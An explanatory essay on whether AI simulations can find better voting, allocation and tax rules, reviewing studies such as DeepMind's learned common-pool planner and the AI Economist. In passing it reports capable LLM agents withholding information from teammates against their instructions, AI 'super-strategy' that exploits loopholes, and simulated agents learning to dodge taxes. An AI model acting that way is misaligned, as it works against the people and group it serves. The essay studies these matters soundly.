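# Can AI simulations find better ways to govern and coordinate, and do more capable agents make coordination harder?

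## The two claims and what each would require

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for a group whose members each pursue their own ends. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's choices or reports into a collective outcome. For example, an auction turns bids into a sale, an electoral system turns ballots into a winner, and a tax schedule turns incomes into payments. Economists have mostly looked for good mechanisms mathematically, under assumptions simple enough to permit a proof. Since the 1990s researchers have also built agent-based models, simulations in which the decisions of many agents produce a collective outcome. For a long time those agents followed simple fixed rules, such as saving a tenth of their income. Now they can be neural networks that learn by trial and error, or large language models (LLMs) that read a description of their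 situation and decide what to do.

This change has raised the hope that researchers can test voting rules, taxes and other institutions on simulated agents thousands of times, and so find rules that serve real groups better than the present ones. It has also raised the worry that more capable agents make it harder to coordinate, which means choosing actions that fit together so that the group does well. If so, good rules may become harder to attain as AI improves.

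### A game with four players

A standard game from experimental economics contains most of the ideas in this debate. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* describes a version in which each of four players starts with 20 units of money and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four. A player who gives x therefore ends with 20 − x, plus 0.4 times the total contribution.

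If all four agents give everything, each ends with 32. If one gives nothing and the other three give everything, that agent ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. If nobody gives, everyone stays at 20. Free riding means taking the benefit of a shared good without contributing to it. A social dilemma is a situation like this one, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but if everyone does, all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

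An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. If this game is played once, the only equilibrium is for nobody to give anything. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* states that, in games of this kind, giving nothing is a player's best move, whatever the others do, if each unit in the pot returns less than one unit to its giver (here it returns 0.4). Giving everything is best for the group if each unit returns more than one unit to the group as a whole (here 1.6).

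A social planner, the person or program that sets the rules or allocates resources, can change the equilibrium. If the planner fines players 0.7 for every unit they keep, keeping a unit nets 0.3 and giving it returns 0.4, so full giving becomes the equilibrium and nobody pays the fine. This is a simple example of mechanism design. *Social Environment Design* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a mechanism as the actions open to each agent and a rule that maps those actions to an outcome. The designer looks for the mechanism whose equilibrium scores highest on the designer's objective.

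### Best by what measure?

Somebody has to supply that objective. Zhang and colleagues list three common ones: the sum of everyone's payoffs (the utilitarian measure), the payoff of the worst-off person (the egalitarian measure), and Nash welfare, which multiplies the n payoffs together and takes the nth root. In the four-player game they all favour full giving. They need not agree elsewhere. Suppose three invented rules would leave the same four people with these payoffs:

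| Rule | Payoffs | Sum | Nash welfare | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32, 32, 32, 32 | 128 | 32.0 | 32 |
| B | 50, 30, 30, 30 | 140 | 34.1 | 30 |
| C | 90, 20, 20, 20 | 150 | 29.1 | 20 |

Each measure gives a different winner. A simulation can supply the payoffs, but running it longer won't determine which of the last three columns to use. "Optimal coordination" means the best outcome the group could reach by some measure of welfare, so the term has no meaning until someone specifies the measure. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) describes the sum as a common choice for a simulated planner. Zhang and colleagues would have the participants vote on the objective before the planner starts work. This is more democratic, but someone still has to choose the voting rule, which is itself a mechanism.

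### The case for simulation

A country might change its voting system once in a generation. Much else changes in the meantime, and nobody can observe the same country under the old system. In his 2021 Cold Takes essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky writes that he suspects social science is so hard to learn from mainly because researchers can seldom run true experiments or make clean comparisons. For example, people who meditate differ from people who don't in many other ways, and a trial that assigns meditation at random is expensive, hard to organise and usually ambiguous in its results.

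Karnofsky then imagines "digital people", software simulations of particular humans that are conscious, have human rights, and can run fast and in many copies. A digital person curious about meditation could have a sped-up copy practice it for several years and see how the copy turned out. Experimenters could pay New Yorkers to make copies who move to Chicago, and any copy that regretted the move could replace itself with another copy of the New York version. Such an experiment is hard to run today because hardly anyone would agree to be randomly assigned a city to live in. He adds that without firm protection for informed consent, the same technology would allow abuse on a huge scale.

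Those are mostly experiments on individuals. An institution acts on a whole group, so the equivalent experiment would copy a town and run it under two constitutions. Karnofsky also assumes that the copies are just like their originals, so whatever the copies do under a new rule, the originals would have done too. Researchers who use today's much cruder agents have to show that resemblance case by case, and this is the larger gap between his picture and present research.

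Oswald (2025), in *Artificial Utopia*, proposes a research agenda for using existing tools to simulate radical democratic institutions. It begins with the citizen assembly, in which a selected panel of citizens deliberates on policy, and the democratic firm, which its workers govern. Both have real examples (the Mondragon Corporation, a large multinational in Spain, is a democratic firm), so modellers can compare their simulations with case studies. They can also go beyond real cases, for example by giving a simulated assembly executive power, whereas most real ones only advise. Oswald argues that many hypotheses about such institutions are impractical or too slow to test in the world, and that testing them in simulation carries much less risk.

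Oswald acknowledges that LLMs learn from the text of particular present-day cultures, and that it is unclear whether they can represent how an assembly or a cooperative might change its members' values. This seems a serious problem for simulating institutions in particular, because a large part of what an institution does may be to change the people who live under it. More elaborate agents may not improve the science either, if each refinement adds parameters that nobody knows how to set.

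In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) forecast that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, possibly including new tools for coordination and governance. AI policy advisers could draft better institutions. AI diplomats could negotiate in private, report only the agreed deal and forget any secrets the two sides had revealed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that advance by pure reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and slower progress where researchers must wait for expensive experiments, as in drug development. Institutional design currently looks more like drug development. Good enough simulations of people would let it advance faster, which matters because MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect trial and error over human lifetimes to be too slow for the changes they foresee.

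*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows how easy such experiments have become to run. Chupilkin built a small market of LLM agents, in which four buyers and four sellers could each trade one unit per period. He kept the agents, their values and their costs the same and changed only the rules of exchange. When a central clearing rule collected sealed offers and matched them, the agents realised 88.6% of the surplus that perfect trading would have created, averaged over four models. When buyers and sellers met in random pairs and each side named one price, they realised 56.4%.

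### How capability could make things worse

People who say capable agents make coordination harder may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

They may mean that the best arrangement takes more computation to find as agents gain options. Ten agents with two options each have 1,024 possible joint choices; with ten options each, they have ten billion. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues point out in *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) that it doesn't matter in practice how good an optimum is if reaching it takes an astronomical amount of computing or communication. But having many possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. The best combination of contributions in the four-player game is obvious, even though there are 194,481 whole-number combinations.

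Computer scientists ask instead how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. No known method solves any NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2023) studies networks of players who each choose between two actions. Finding the pattern of choices with the highest total welfare is tractable when players want to match their neighbours, as with a shared technology, but NP-hard when they want to differ, as when one neighbour's contribution to a public good makes another's unnecessary. Finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard in both settings, and *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* proves that it is NP-hard even in symmetric games with two players.

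These are worst-case results, so they leave room for methods that usually succeed, or that find a good arrangement rather than the best one. Hamilton and colleagues stress that growing societies also reorganise to cope with harder problems, by adding layers of hierarchy and dividing labour. The theorems concern the size and type of the game, so concluding that more capable agents make it harder to optimise requires a further assumption, that such agents bring more options or more tangled interests.

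A different worry is that capable agents will exploit rules that worked on weaker ones. The planner's fine of 0.7 works only if the planner knows what each player has. Suppose one player learns to hide 10 of its 20 units, gives the other 10 and pays no fine. It ends with 38 units and the three honest players with 28 each. Without the trick, it would have given everything and all four would have ended with 32. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply this skill along with the better institutions. They call it "super-strategy", which includes bending rules, exploiting loopholes and playing adversaries off against one another. Agents that keep learning make the planner's task harder, because they will have changed by the time its rules take effect. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) describes such a planner's environment as growing more complex over time.

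Finally, more capable agents may not be more willing to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Greater capability should reduce miscoordination, but it isn't obvious that it would reduce conflict. AI agents that each serve their owner faithfully can still conflict if the owners' interests diverge. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents with no conflict of interest. The agents lost nothing by sharing information, and their instructions told them all to maximise the group's revenue, but several capable models still withheld information.

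### The opposite expectation

There is decent evidence that people who reason better also coordinate better. In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise similar, and had their members repeatedly play a two-person social dilemma. Cooperation rates started out similar, then rose to almost full cooperation in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. The published version, *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), reports that intelligence has a large positive long-run effect on cooperation.

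Repetition probably matters a great deal. In a single round of the four-player game, a player who reasons well and cares only about money gives nothing. Now suppose the game may continue and the other three will stop giving for good once anyone free rides. A free rider then gains 12 now (44 instead of 32) and loses 12 in every later round (20 instead of 32). If each round has at least an even chance of leading to another, the free rider can expect at least one later round on average. Free riding then no longer pays, but a player has to look ahead to see this.

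Better reasoning may push players towards an equilibrium, and whether the group benefits depends on which equilibria the game has. Full giving is not an equilibrium of a single round. When the game is repeated, full giving and giving nothing are both equilibria, and reasoning alone does not determine which one the players reach. A good rule can change the set of equilibria, and agents that can make binding or checkable promises might change it too.

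### What would count as evidence

To support the hope, a rule found in simulation has to work for the agents who will live under it, and work better than the rule they would otherwise have had. Success in simulation is limited evidence of this, because a rule that works well for one model can work badly for another. In Chupilkin's market, the continuous double auction (agents arrive one at a time and accept a standing offer or post their own) was the best of the five rules for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 81.4% of the possible surplus, and the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 35.2%. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) explains more generally that an institution's performance depends on how participants understand and respond to its rules, as well as on the rules themselves.

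How well a system of government works depends on conditions as well as on the agents. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let LLM agents write and vote on their own laws for a simulated fishery. A fishery is a common-pool resource, meaning a shared stock that anyone can draw on and that overuse can destroy. Self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but gave no advantage when scarcity was fatal.

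Evidence for a rule meant to govern people has to include tests with people. An allocation rule learned from simulated copies of human players has been tested this way, but many simulated policies have not. *The AI Economist* (2021), which used simulation to design taxes, describes its results as a first step that is not ready for real-world policy. Designers can test a rule for AI agents on the same models that will use it, at least until someone replaces those models.

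The worry that more capable agents make coordination harder has a stricter requirement. Outcomes must get worse as capability rises while the game, the rules, the number of agents, their information and their instructions stay fixed. Yadav and colleagues found that general capability and group performance were nearly unrelated across the eight models they tested (a correlation of 0.16). This is evidence against the idea that capability brings cooperation, but it does not show that capability makes cooperation harder.

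It is also hard to vary capability alone. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that a model's provider explains more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Comparing a strong model from one company with a weak one from another may therefore mostly compare the companies' training methods. Two kinds of test would isolate capability better: giving the same model more or less time to reason, and testing a fixed rule against the same learning agents at successive stages of their training.

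"Worse" also has to mean lower welfare, not just a smaller share of the optimum. If a group used to get 80 out of a possible 100 and now gets 120 out of a possible 200, its share of the optimum has fallen from 80% to 60%, but its welfare has risen by 50%.

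## An allocation rule learned from copies of human players

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind recorded people sharing a common pool and trained neural networks to imitate them. A program then searched for a better allocation rule by trying out rules on these networks, and new groups of paid human players played under the rule it found.

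### The game and one worked round

Four players share a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round a social planner offers each player part of the pool. The player keeps some of the offer and returns the rest, and each returned unit grows to 1.4 units. The units a player keeps are that player's surplus, which the experimenters convert into money. If the pool empties, it never recovers. Unlike in an open fishery, players cannot take more than they are offered, so the planner has more control than most managers of a shared resource.

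The pool follows this formula, up to the maximum of 200:

next pool = current pool − total offered + 1.4 × total returned

The published paper writes the growth factor as 1 + r, with r = 0.4. An earlier version, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), gives r as 1.4, which would multiply returns by 2.4. The published value is correct, because a results screen in the earlier version shows the planner handing out all 200 units, the players returning 42, and the pool ending the round at 58.8, which is 1.4 × 42.

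A full pool refills completely if the players return five-sevenths (about 71%) of what they receive. They can then keep 57 units between them in every round, or almost 2,300 over a 40-round game. If they keep everything in the first round, they get only 200 units in total.

The researchers wrote several simple rules by hand to compare with the learned one. These rules share a formula. If R is the pool, cᵢ is what player i returned in the last round and C is what all four returned, the planner offers player i

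w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/C

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. At w = 1 everyone gets an equal share, at w = 0 shares are proportional to what each player returned, and at w = 0.5 the rule mixes the two equally. The first round's offers are always equal.

Suppose each player receives 50 units in the first round, three of them return 25, and the fourth returns nothing. The free rider has 50 units in hand and the others have 25 each. The next pool is 200 − 200 + 1.4 × 75 = 105, and the next offers are:

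| Rule | Each player who returned 25 | The player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (w = 1) | 26.25 | 26.25 |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 30.63 | 13.13 |
| Proportional (w = 0) | 35 | 0 |

Under the equal rule, a player gets back only 0.35 units in the next round for each unit returned, so this is a social dilemma much like the contribution game described earlier. Under the proportional rule, the player gets back the full 1.4 units. As long as the pool is below its maximum, the proportional rule in effect splits it into four private accounts that grow by 40% a round. This removes the reward for free riding, but a player who returns nothing even once then receives nothing, so has nothing to return and is out for the rest of the game.

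### Training the clones and the planner

Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing 537 games, 303 under hand-written or random rules and 234 under a prototype planner. They used the recordings to train behavioural clones, neural networks that imitate the recorded players. In each round, a clone takes in nine numbers (the four current offers, the four amounts returned in the previous round and the size of the pool) and predicts what share of its offer a person would return. It has a memory, so its prediction can depend on the whole game so far. The method makes no assumption about whether people are selfish, fair-minded or good at arithmetic.

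The team kept four of the many clone versions saved during training, choosing those whose simulated games gave a high surplus under the hand-written rules and a low surplus under the random rule. These may not be the most accurate predictors, which makes the later tests on people more necessary.

The planner is another neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. Its score was the four clones' total surplus over 40 rounds. In each round it divided the pool into five parts, one for each player and one that stayed in the pool. Its design made it treat the players interchangeably, so it could not favour player 1 over player 3 unless they had behaved differently.

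### The first test on people

In the first experiment, 640 new people in 160 groups played for 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of four rules. They did not know how long the game would last, and their pay depended only on the rounds up to a randomly chosen one, so they had little reason to wait until the end to free ride. The table reports inequality as a Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all players end with the same surplus) to 1 (one player has all of it).

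| Rule | Surplus | Gini coefficient | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Share of those with all four players still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5% | All |
| Mixed | Low | About 0.1 | 30% | All |
| Proportional | Highest of the hand-written rules | Just under 0.4 | 60% | None |
| Learned planner | About 150% above proportional | Just over 0.2 | 65% | 55% |

The equal and mixed rules have low Gini coefficients mainly because nobody earned much under them. The learned planner's clearest advantage was in surplus. It kept games going about as often as the proportional rule did. On these figures, all four players lasted to the end in about 36% of the planner's games, not far above the mixed rule's 30%.

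The learned planner also changed the relationship between surplus and inequality. Among games that lasted, a higher surplus went with more inequality under the proportional rule (a correlation of 0.69) but less under the learned planner (−0.5). This is a little surprising, because the planner's score didn't include equality. A likely reason is that four active players who each return enough keep the pool fuller than one player can, whereas the games that lasted under the proportional rule were those in which some players had already dropped out.

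### Turning the planner into a rule people can read

A neural network that hands out money is hard to explain to the people who receive it. Koster and colleagues therefore studied the planner's behaviour and looked for a simple formula that would do the same job.

The planner punished free riders briefly, usually withholding offers for one to five rounds before making a fairly generous one to bring the player back in. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was large. To check that pool size was the cause, the researchers gave the planner false figures. When they cut the reported pool by 90%, it allocated much as the proportional rule does, and when they inflated the figure, it divided the pool more equally.

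They added this pattern to the earlier formula by making w depend on the pool: w = (R/200)^k. They tried 101 values of k on the clones, and k = 22 produced the highest surplus. With this exponent, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The weight on equal shares, w, is 1 at 200 units, 0.32 at 190, 0.10 at 180 and less than 0.01 at 150. In the worked round above, with 105 units left, the free rider would get almost nothing. Once the other three had rebuilt the pool to 190, the same player would get about 15 units, enough to start taking part again. Versions of the formula that readmitted players earlier did worse on the clones because the offers were too small to be useful.

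The second experiment compared this "interpolating" rule with the learned planner and the proportional rule, using 40 groups for each. As simulations with the clones had predicted, the interpolating rule did about as well as the planner. Both produced more surplus than the proportional rule, with no detectable difference between them, and the interpolating rule led to a lower Gini coefficient than either of the others.

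This is probably the best evidence for the whole method, because the clones predicted how people would behave under a rule that was not in their training data. The rule was not far from that data, though, since the recorded games covered fixed values of w from across the range, and the interpolating rule mostly switched between kinds of offer that the recorded players had already faced.

For the third experiment, the team trained new clones on 990 games, including games under the successful rules, and trained a new planner on those clones. With 80 groups under each, players earned somewhat more under the new planner than under the interpolating rule, again with more inequality. But the players clearly preferred the interpolating rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. The instructions may explain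 some of this preference, since people under the interpolating rule read a description of how it worked, whereas people under the planner read only that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible.

So the planner outperformed the alternatives on the measure it was trained to maximise but did worse on others that people cared about. Changing the score to correct this involves a trade-off. When Koster and colleagues added a penalty for inequality in simulation, the Gini coefficient fell, but so did the surplus.

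A fourth experiment tested whether the results depended on players' inexperience. Eighty groups played three games in a row, half under the new planner and half under the proportional rule. The proportional groups also got an explicit hint that the pool would last if everyone kept 29% of each offer. The planner's groups still earned more in all three games, and their surplus rose from the first game to the third, while the proportional groups' surplus fell.

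### The price in human games

The second planner was trained on 990 games. The third experiment added 163 and the fourth about 240, for a total of roughly 1,390 games with 4,952 people. The first planner alone needed 537 human games before anyone could test it.

The first planner trained on 128 million simulated games, in 500,000 updates of 256 games each. That is about 240,000 simulated games for every human game recorded. Koster and colleagues ran all their training on a single graphics processor in less than a day.

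Simulation therefore made the search far faster, but people were still needed to provide the recordings and test the resulting rule. Once the clones existed, trying another 101 rules in the same game took almost no extra work. A different game would need new recordings and a new test. This is practical when a game takes half an hour and players come from a crowdsourcing website. There are no 537 recorded histories of a country adopting a new constitution, and collecting them would mean going through the slow process that simulation was supposed to replace.

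All the players lived in the UK or the USA, so the clones may not represent people elsewhere. The researchers also collected no demographic data, so they cannot tell whether the rule works better for some groups than for others.

### Letting players vote on the rule

In the common-pool study, the researchers chose total surplus as the objective. In an earlier project from the same laboratory, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let the players choose the objective by training a planner to win their votes.

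Their game resembles the contribution game in which the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6, except that the players may start out unequal. One "head" player receives 10 coins in every round, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. The planner decides how to divide the pot. The researchers compared their planner with three rules that people have defended on philosophical grounds. Suppose that the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4, that the head player gives 5 coins, and that the others give all they have. The pot is then 1.6 × 17 = 27.2 coins, and the rules divide it as follows:

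| Rule | Basis of the division | Head player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins given | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of endowment given | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each group played ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, then voted on which to play again for money. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the four votes, so players had no reason to vote against the rule they preferred. The clones used to train the planner also voted, and the probability that a clone voted for a rule depended on its payouts relative to its endowment.

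Among 2,508 people, the learned rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. When the players were most unequal, its share against the liberal egalitarian rule was 47.4%, which is not reliably different from a tie. The learned rule is close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it gave almost nothing back to players who contributed less than about half of their endowment.

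To test whether the human recordings were useful, the researchers also trained a second planner on simulated players that learned to maximise their own returns. The AI Economist, the tax-design project mentioned earlier, models its workers the same way. Of 736 new players, 57.2% preferred the planner trained on human clones. When endowments were unequal, the other planner had learned to pay the three poorer players and neglect the head player. Real head players soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. With equal endowments the two planners did about equally well, so imitating humans seems to have helped most where people's responses to unfairness affected the outcome.

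People did worse than the program at the planner's job. The researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour, paid them £2 for each vote they won, and had them divide the pot for new groups. The learned rule won 62.4% of the votes against them. The human planners responded less than the rule did to what players gave, and in particular they under-rewarded poorer players who gave generously. But an hour's practice at a laboratory game is a weak proxy for what legislators and economists know about taxation.

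The problem of choosing a measure remains when votes are the score. Usually three of the four players are poorer than the fourth, so a planner that maximises votes could in principle sacrifice the fourth player's interests. In this game the planner had a reason not to, because the group needed the head player's contributions. A minority with nothing the majority needs would lack that protection.

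### Which comes first, the players or the rule?

People behave differently under different rules. A planner therefore needs clones that behave as people would under its final rule, but researchers can't record people playing under that rule until the planner has found it. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, describe this as a general paradox for mechanism design that relies on human data. (Eight of the review's nine authors also worked on the common-pool experiment, so these are criticisms from people who know the method well and would like it to succeed.)

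The common-pool team dealt with the paradox partly by recording games under a prototype planner and partly by retraining. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) made the retraining systematic. It used the same unequal contribution game and began with a random rule, so that the designers' ideas about good rules would not shape the result. In each cycle, groups of people played two games under the current rule and voted for the one they preferred. Since the rule was the same in both games, their preferences reflected only differences in how people happened to play. The researchers added these games to all the earlier ones, trained new clones on the full set, and had the planner compete against a copy of itself for the clones' votes. New people then played under the improved rule.

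The process settled after seven cycles, which used 414 groups, 1,656 people and about $40,000. The final rule won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. The p-value was just under 0.06, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the safer conclusion is that the rule matched a strong rival rather than beat it. The more impressive result is that the procedure started from a random rule and arrived at one very like the Democratic AI rule, with about a quarter of the data (1,242 games compared with 4,809).

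Balaguer and colleagues also measured how quickly the clones went out of date. Clones trained on data from the first two cycles had a normalised prediction error of 23.3% on players from the fourth cycle, and adding data from the third cycle reduced it to 13.8%. People had changed their behaviour as the rule changed, and the older clones' training data did not include those later changes. The researchers therefore limited the planner to 2,000 updates in each intermediate cycle, to keep it close to the conditions in the clones' training data, and allowed it 10,000 in the last.

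The loop eases the paradox by taking small steps, but people have to live under each intermediate rule. This is harmless in a game with a bonus of a few dollars. Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge that their method currently suits only settings where it is safe to gather data under unfinished policies. They suggest starting from simulated data or ruling out harmful policies in advance, but either remedy brings back some of the assumptions the method was built to avoid.

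### Players who adapt, collude or all switch at once

Small steps help only if behaviour changes gradually. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone. Once enough people own one, nearly everybody wants one, and the group jumps from one equilibrium to another. Clones trained before the jump have no data on how people behave after it. Large reforms may well work this way, since many aim to move a society from an equilibrium of mutual distrust to one of cooperation.

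Researchers could instead estimate what people want and calculate how they would act under a new rule. In principle, this copes better with jumps. But researchers seldom observe people making choices outside an equilibrium, so several sets of preferences may explain the same data and imply different behavior under the new rule.

Nothing in the training guarantees that a learned rule will hold up against players who set out to exploit it, and Tacchetti and colleagues think it may well be possible to train a player that seriously disrupts one. The common-pool planner tends to bring free riders back with a generous offer, which looks like an obvious target. The fourth experiment is mildly reassuring because groups did better with practice, but those players had only about 80 rounds to find a weakness and no description of the planner's policy. Players who know that their choices will train the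 next planner could also misbehave on purpose, to push it towards a rule that favours them. The clones would then copy this misbehaviour, and a later test on honest players might not reveal the problem.

One way to prepare a planner for players who keep learning is to train it with simulated players who also learn. Balaguer, Koster and colleagues (2022) trained mechanisms this way in *The Good Shepherd* and tested them with both artificial learners and people. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the training as two nested loops. In the inner loop, simulated players adapt quickly to a fixed rule. In the outer loop, the planner slowly changes the rule based on how the players eventually behave under it. The resulting rule also raised contributions among human players, but the approach depends on simulated players learning roughly as people do.

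Later work has extended the idea without adding much evidence about people. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, the planner infers players' hidden traits from their behaviour while it designs their incentives, so it need not assume that everyone comes from the same set of clones. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, replace the single pool with a network of overlapping pools in which some members have many more connections than others. In their simulations, equal sharing reduced cooperation to almost zero, while proportional sharing kept it at about 50% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A learned planner raised cooperation to close to 100% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

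Oin and colleagues also reduced their planner to simpler rules. On regular networks, where everyone has the same number of connections, the rule depends on the state of the local pool, as the interpolating rule does. On uneven networks, it depends on how well connected each pool is. It protects members of the least connected pools from falling into poverty, rewards contributions in moderately connected pools, and redistributes around the hubs. The agreement with the DeepMind result is encouraging and shows that the principle can survive a change of game. But the agents in this study follow a fixed formula for imitating more successful neighbours, and people on such a network might respond differently.

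## Tax and hospital rules found in simulated economies

The DeepMind planners learned from recordings of people. An older approach searches for rules without involving people. Researchers give artificial agents their own goals, let them learn by trial and error, and look for the rules under which the agents do best. Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues at Salesforce Research applied this approach to income tax in *The AI Economist*, which first appeared in April 2020 and was published in revised form in *Science Advances* in 2022. The work is now dated, but later projects have kept its structure and some of its problems.

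### An economy of wood and stone

The simulated world, later named Gather-Trade-Build, is a small grid on which four agents collect wood and stone, sell them to one another for coins, and build houses. Building a house takes one unit of each material and earns the builder between 11 and 22 coins, depending on skill. Every action takes labour, and building takes the most. An agent's utility is the value of its coins (each extra coin is worth a little less than the last) minus its total labour.

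Each game lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner sets the marginal tax rate (the rate on each extra coin of income) for each of seven brackets copied from the 2018 US federal schedule. At year's end, the program collects the tax and splits it equally among the agents. The planner receives data on what the agents own and trade, but not on how skilled they are.

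As in the nested training described earlier, the agents learn in an inner loop and the planner in an outer loop. Here both learn at the same time, which makes training unstable because a change on one side alters what works best on the other. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes first, then gradually raised the maximum tax rate from 10% to 100%. The planner's early choices were close to random, so the agents practised with many different tax schedules before the planner began to optimise.

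The trained agents divided up the work without being told to. The least skilled gathered and sold materials, while the most skilled bought materials and built. This division matches ordinary economic reasoning, and without taxes it produced very unequal incomes.

### The planner's objective

The planner's main score is productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − Gini × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of agents, so it is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything. Here are two invented economies of four agents:

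| Coins after tax | Productivity | Gini | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 140 | 200 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 66.7 |
| 30, 35, 40, 55 | 160 | 0.125 | 0.833 | 133.3 |

The second economy produces a fifth less but scores twice as much, because the score gives more weight to poorer agents' coins. With four agents, the formula multiplies out to 2 times the poorest agent's coins, plus 4/3 times the next poorest's, plus 2/3 times the third's, plus nothing for the richest agent's. The richest agent's work therefore affects the score only through what it brings the others in trade and tax. The score also doesn't count labour, so the planner gains nothing by letting anyone rest.

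### Gains over existing rules

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a free market (no taxes), the US federal schedule, and a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The Saez formula sets the marginal rate at each income level to

(1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

where g is the weight that society gives to people above that income, a describes how incomes are distributed around it, and e is the elasticity. The elasticity is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra coin. It matters enormously. If g is 0.4 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 26%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 9%.

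In the 2020 version, the planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula, which came second, ahead of the US schedule and the free market. Compared with the free market, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so its score was roughly 31% higher.

The revised version of *The AI Economist* gave the Saez formula a more favorable test by using the elasticity that worked best for it. That value was about 3, whereas a standard regression on the agents' incomes gave about 0.87. The formula assumes that people respond to taxes independently, and these agents didn't. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the best builder bought fewer materials, prices fell, and the gatherers earned less, although none of them was in that bracket. The planner's lead over the formula was 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. In one of the six scenarios,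 the planner had no statistically significant lead over the US schedule.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a much simpler economy, in which 100 agents each decide once how much to work. The Saez formula is optimal in theory here, and the planner arrived at almost the same tax rates. This is good evidence that two-level learning works as an optimisation method.

The highest-skilled agent also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes, under both the planner's taxes and the Saez taxes. For example, the rate might be 60% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 20% above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years then pays 120 in tax, but one that earns all 200 in a single year pays 80. The planner still kept its lead, because it had trained against agents that were learning to do this.

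### Three weaknesses

Tacchetti and colleagues criticise the planner's tax rates as politically implausible. They write that marginal rates in the original study were above 50% at every income and reached 80% for people on lower incomes. The equal split of the revenue made this slightly less harsh, because low-skilled agents received more than they had paid in, but they still kept very little of each extra coin they earned. The planner was also not rewarded for choosing a schedule that people would vote for.

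A second weakness is how the simulation models the response of labour to taxes. Tacchetti and colleagues note that optimal rates can range from about 20% to 80% depending on the elasticity economists assume. The AI Economist doesn't assume an elasticity directly, but its agents' responses depend on a utility function and the labour required for each action, both of which the researchers chose. They set these values so that agents would have to think strategically and the spread of incomes would roughly match that of the United States. Many different responses to taxation could produce the same spread of incomes, so this match is weak evidence that the agents react to taxes as Americans do.

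The learned tax schedules also changed with the map. In a version where water divided the world in two, the planner taxed fairly high incomes more lightly than low ones when the two most skilled agents lived on the side with more resources, and more heavily when they didn't. Zheng and colleagues regard this as evidence of adaptability, and say that no intuitive explanation of the schedules is possible. The planner did adapt, but a finance ministry would need to know which map its own economy resembled before choosing a schedule.

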